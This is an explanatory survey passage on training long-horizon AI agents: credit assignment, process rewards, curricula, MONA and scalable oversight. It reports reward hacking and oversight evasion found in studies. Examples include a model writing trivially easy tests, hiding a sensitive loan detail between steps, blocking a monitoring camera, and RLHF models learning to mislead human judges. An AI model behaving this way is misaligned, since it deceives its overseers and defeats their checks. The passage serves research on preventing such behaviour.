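Ruosong Wang and colleagues proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) that, under certain assumptions, the number of episodes an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows only with the logarithm of the episode's length. Making episodes 100 times as long, from 100 steps to 10,000, would only double that logarithm.

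The proof assumes that:

- the environment has a limited number of states and actions, and the agent recognises a state when it returns to it
- the environment follows the same rules at every step
- the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1, however long the episode is.

Suppose an environment has 10 states with 3 possible actions in each, which makes 30 state-action pairs. In an episode of 3,000 steps, the agent tries each pair 100 times on average. A long episode gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, but also more evidence about what each action does.

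A language-model agent rarely gets this benefit. Its state includes everything it has read and written, so it almost never returns to an earlier state, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The result also covers only the number of episodes, not the amount of computing. In the example, twice as many episodes, each 100 times as long, would still take 200 times as many steps. The algorithm in the 2020 proof was too slow for practical use, but Zhang, Ji and Du found an efficient one in 2021 that keeps the weak dependence on episode length.

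How hard a long task is to learn depends a lot on whether the agent can work out what each step contributed. The theorem weakens the claim that length alone makes these tasks hard.

### Finding the step that mattered

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to repair a program. The twelfth action deletes a file the agent will need later, and the attempt fails. If training uses only the final result, it discourages all 200 actions equally. Over many attempts, the good actions also appear in successes, where training reinforces them, but longer episodes require more attempts to correct the error.

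A value function can locate the mistake sooner, as it does in RECAP, because its prediction drops after the twelfth action. But it first has to learn to make such predictions. Temporal-difference learning, a common method, adjusts each prediction towards the next one, so information about the result moves backwards slowly. Training every prediction directly on the final result avoids this delay, but luck later in the episode makes the estimates noisy.

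Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed another approach in *RUDDER* (2019). A network reads the episode and predicts the final return after each step. The change in its prediction then becomes the reward for that step. A robot's failed attempt to stack a bowl might look like this:

| What the robot has just done | Predicted return | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 | – |
| Gripped the bowl at an awkward angle | 0.2 | −0.4 |
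| Carried the bowl to the stack | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dropped the bowl | 0 | −0.2 |

Most of the penalty falls on the bad grip, so the agent does not have to connect the grip with a much later accident. The three rewards and the starting prediction add up to zero, the true return. Redistributing the rewards does not change the best policy as long as their total stays the same.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods. It also improved scores in Atari games, mostly those where the reward comes late. But its predicting network needs both successes and failures to learn from, so RUDDER helps little while only one episode in a thousand succeeds.

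*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons instead of predictions. When several attempts at a task reach the same state, such as the same page of an online shop, the algorithm compares the results of the different actions the agent took there. This raised success rates over GRPO, which compares whole attempts, by more than 12 percentage points on the household tasks of ALFWorld and more than 9 on the shopping tasks of WebShop. It needs no extra attempts or human labels. But like the 2020 theorem, it relies on recurring states, and attempts at a large software project may share few states after the first minutes.

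### Rewards for separate steps

Training can also use a *process reward*, which scores each step, instead of an *outcome reward* for the end result alone. The early experiments used mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Both produced similar numbers of correct answers, but scoring the steps produced sounder reasoning. The best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the problems it answered correctly, down from 14.0% in earlier work.

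In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels, each judging one step of a solution. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on outcomes. At ten seconds per label, the labeling would take one person about 2,200 hours.

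*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced these labels by having a language model finish the solution several times from each step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This works for short solutions, but the compute required grows quickly with length. At eight attempts per step, an agent's episode of 200 steps would need 1,600 continuations. Each would cover half the episode on average, so together they would take as much compute as 800 full episodes.

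DeepSeek's researchers tried process rewards while developing R1 and abandoned them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. The policy also exploited the model that scored the steps.

#### Process rewards for agents

An agent's actions, such as clicks or commands, are easier to separate into steps than a page of reasoning. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), Choudhury estimated the value of each action from later results and trained agents on these estimates. On ALFWorld, 3-billion-parameter models trained this way outperformed agents based on the much stronger GPT-4o.

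RLAnything, described earlier, adds a judge's verdicts on each step to the final result. It compares each step only with steps at the same position in other attempts. Wang and colleagues report that the whole system raised success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 39.0% to 60.2%, and that training the policy with a fixed judge accounted for 12.1 percentage points of the gain.

They also work out how reliable the judge has to be. Let p₊ be the chance that it approves a step from a successful attempt, and p₋ the chance that it rejects a step from a failed one. If p₊ + p₋ is more than 1, enough verdicts will distinguish the two. With m verdicts per step, the chance of ranking them correctly is at least

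1 − exp(−m(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² / 4)

If p₊ is 0.7 and p₋ is 0.6, 100 verdicts give a correct ranking at least 89% of the time. For the three verdicts that the researchers used, the formula guarantees only 6.5%, although the real figure could be much higher. The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent.

These agents took at most 30 steps per training episode on desktop tasks and 40 in the text game. Scoring steps helped on tasks of this length, but a task that takes a person two days may involve thousands of steps, many of which make sense only given earlier ones.

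### Starting with short episodes

Suppose a task has ten stages and an untrained agent gets through each stage half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts. If it starts just before the last stage, it succeeds in half its attempts and can learn quickly. Once it completes that stage reliably, the designers can start it one stage earlier.

In 2018, Salimans and Chen trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge using a single human demonstration. Their agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording, then from earlier and earlier points. It eventually scored 74,500 points, more than the demonstration. The method requires resetting the environment to any recorded state, which is simple for a game but may be impossible for a kitchen or a live website.

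Another kind of curriculum builds long problems from short ones. In *h1* (2025), Motwani and colleagues chained school mathematics problems together so that each answer became part of the next question. They rewarded only the final answer and gradually lengthened the chains. Accuracy on harder competition problems rose by up to 2.06 times. The chains need no new human labels, because a computer can work out the final answer from the answers to the separate problems.

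Both methods shorten the delay between an action and its result, which helps with credit assignment. They still require a check at the end, and a person may be unable to judge finished work that took an agent several days.

### Splitting the work so that people can judge it

A person who can't judge a whole task may be able to judge its parts. OpenAI tried this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the book. People supplied demonstrations and comparisons for these smaller summarising tasks. A book of 100,000 words takes almost seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, but a person can judge the summary of one passage in minutes.

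People who had read the whole book rated the model's summaries. About 5% earned 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and 15% earned 5 out of 7. Many read like a list of events rather than a coherent account. A labeller who sees one passage can't know that a minor character will turn out to be the murderer, so the summaries at every level can be good and the final one can still omit something important.

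This limits how useful the method is for the tasks in METR's tests. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The tasks that are easiest to split are therefore the least like the long tasks that are hard to judge.

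### MONA: approval instead of later results

Long episodes also give an agent room to prepare an exploit in one step and collect the reward in a later one. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to remove the incentive. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the whole return that follows it. MONA trains the action at step t only on the reward at that step plus an overseer's approval:

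r_t + approval_t

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance how they would help. TAMER also relied on its trainers to make this kind of forecast.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them:

| The agent's tests | Overseer's approval | Later reward for passing |
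|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 6 | 7 |
| So easy that almost any program passes | 2 | 10 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they lead to a higher reward later. MONA favours the thorough ones.

The researchers tried a similar task with a language model. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy, and its programs got worse while its reward rose. It did not learn to do this with MONA. In a second task, the model reviewed loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training taught it to disguise a sensitive detail about the applicant in the first step and pass it to the second, but training with MONA did not.

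The third test was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera was supposed to stop the agent once it had pushed one in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view with a box and then pushed in more. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

#### What MONA may give up

Under MONA, an overseer has to recognise a good action before its results are known. If an agent found an excellent strategy that looked pointless at first, MONA would discourage it, while ordinary training would reinforce it once it succeeded. The method therefore loses the most performance on tasks where people have poor foresight, which may be the tasks for which a developer most wants a capable agent.

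MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step, such as an answer that flatters the overseer. And if the overseer learns to approve whatever led to high rewards in earlier episodes, the incentive that MONA was meant to remove comes back.

On a long task, an agent can receive approval at every step instead of waiting until the end. But a person could not rate each of a million actions, so a developer would have to train a model to predict the person's approval, and the policy could exploit that model's errors.

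### Assistants that help people judge

Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation becomes more expensive as reasoning and interactions get longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help once tasks approach expert difficulty. In 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had proposed a systematic form of such help in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They call it *recursive reward modelling*, and it works as follows:

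1. People train assistants on tasks that they can judge by themselves.
2. The assistants help people judge a harder task. For the design of a computer chip, one might measure its speed, another might estimate how much heat it gives off, and a third might look for security flaws.
3. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements and trains an agent to design chips.
4. The new agent can then help people judge tasks that are harder still.

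The scheme requires that, at every level, judging a task is easier than doing it. It also requires the assistants to report honestly and accurately, because their mistakes become part of the next agent's reward. If each level preserved 95% of the accuracy of the one below, five levels would preserve about 77%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows that people need help with evaluation. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18.3 for programming.

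Assistance has helped people in several experiments. In 2022, an OpenAI team led by William Saunders trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a critic for code. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also invented problems. People working with the critic reported fewer invented problems than the critic did alone.

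*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested human judges who had to answer questions about a story they could not read. Two models that knew the story argued for different answers. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The setting resembles a long episode that nobody has time to watch, but the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the system had checked against the story, and each question had one correct answer.

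Results are less encouraging when the assistant is much weaker than the system it has to check. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) used games between models and measured the gap in general ability on the Elo scale from chess. A gap of 400 points normally gives the stronger player about a 91% chance of winning. At that gap, the overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates but only 10.0% of attempts to find a deliberately hidden flaw in code. Models played both sides, so the study does not show how much better a team of people and assistants would do.

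### Where people still step in

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

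OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They cover tasks that agents completed without help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026). Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

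Real work seems to be harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks of 4 hours. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time, since an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

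Whether such an agent is useful can depend on how long people need to check its work. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person six hours, and completes 35 of them. Before checking, it saves 210 hours of work. If a person needs an hour to check each result, the checks take 100 hours and the agent still saves 110. If a reliable check takes more than 2.1 hours, people would save time by doing all the tasks themselves.
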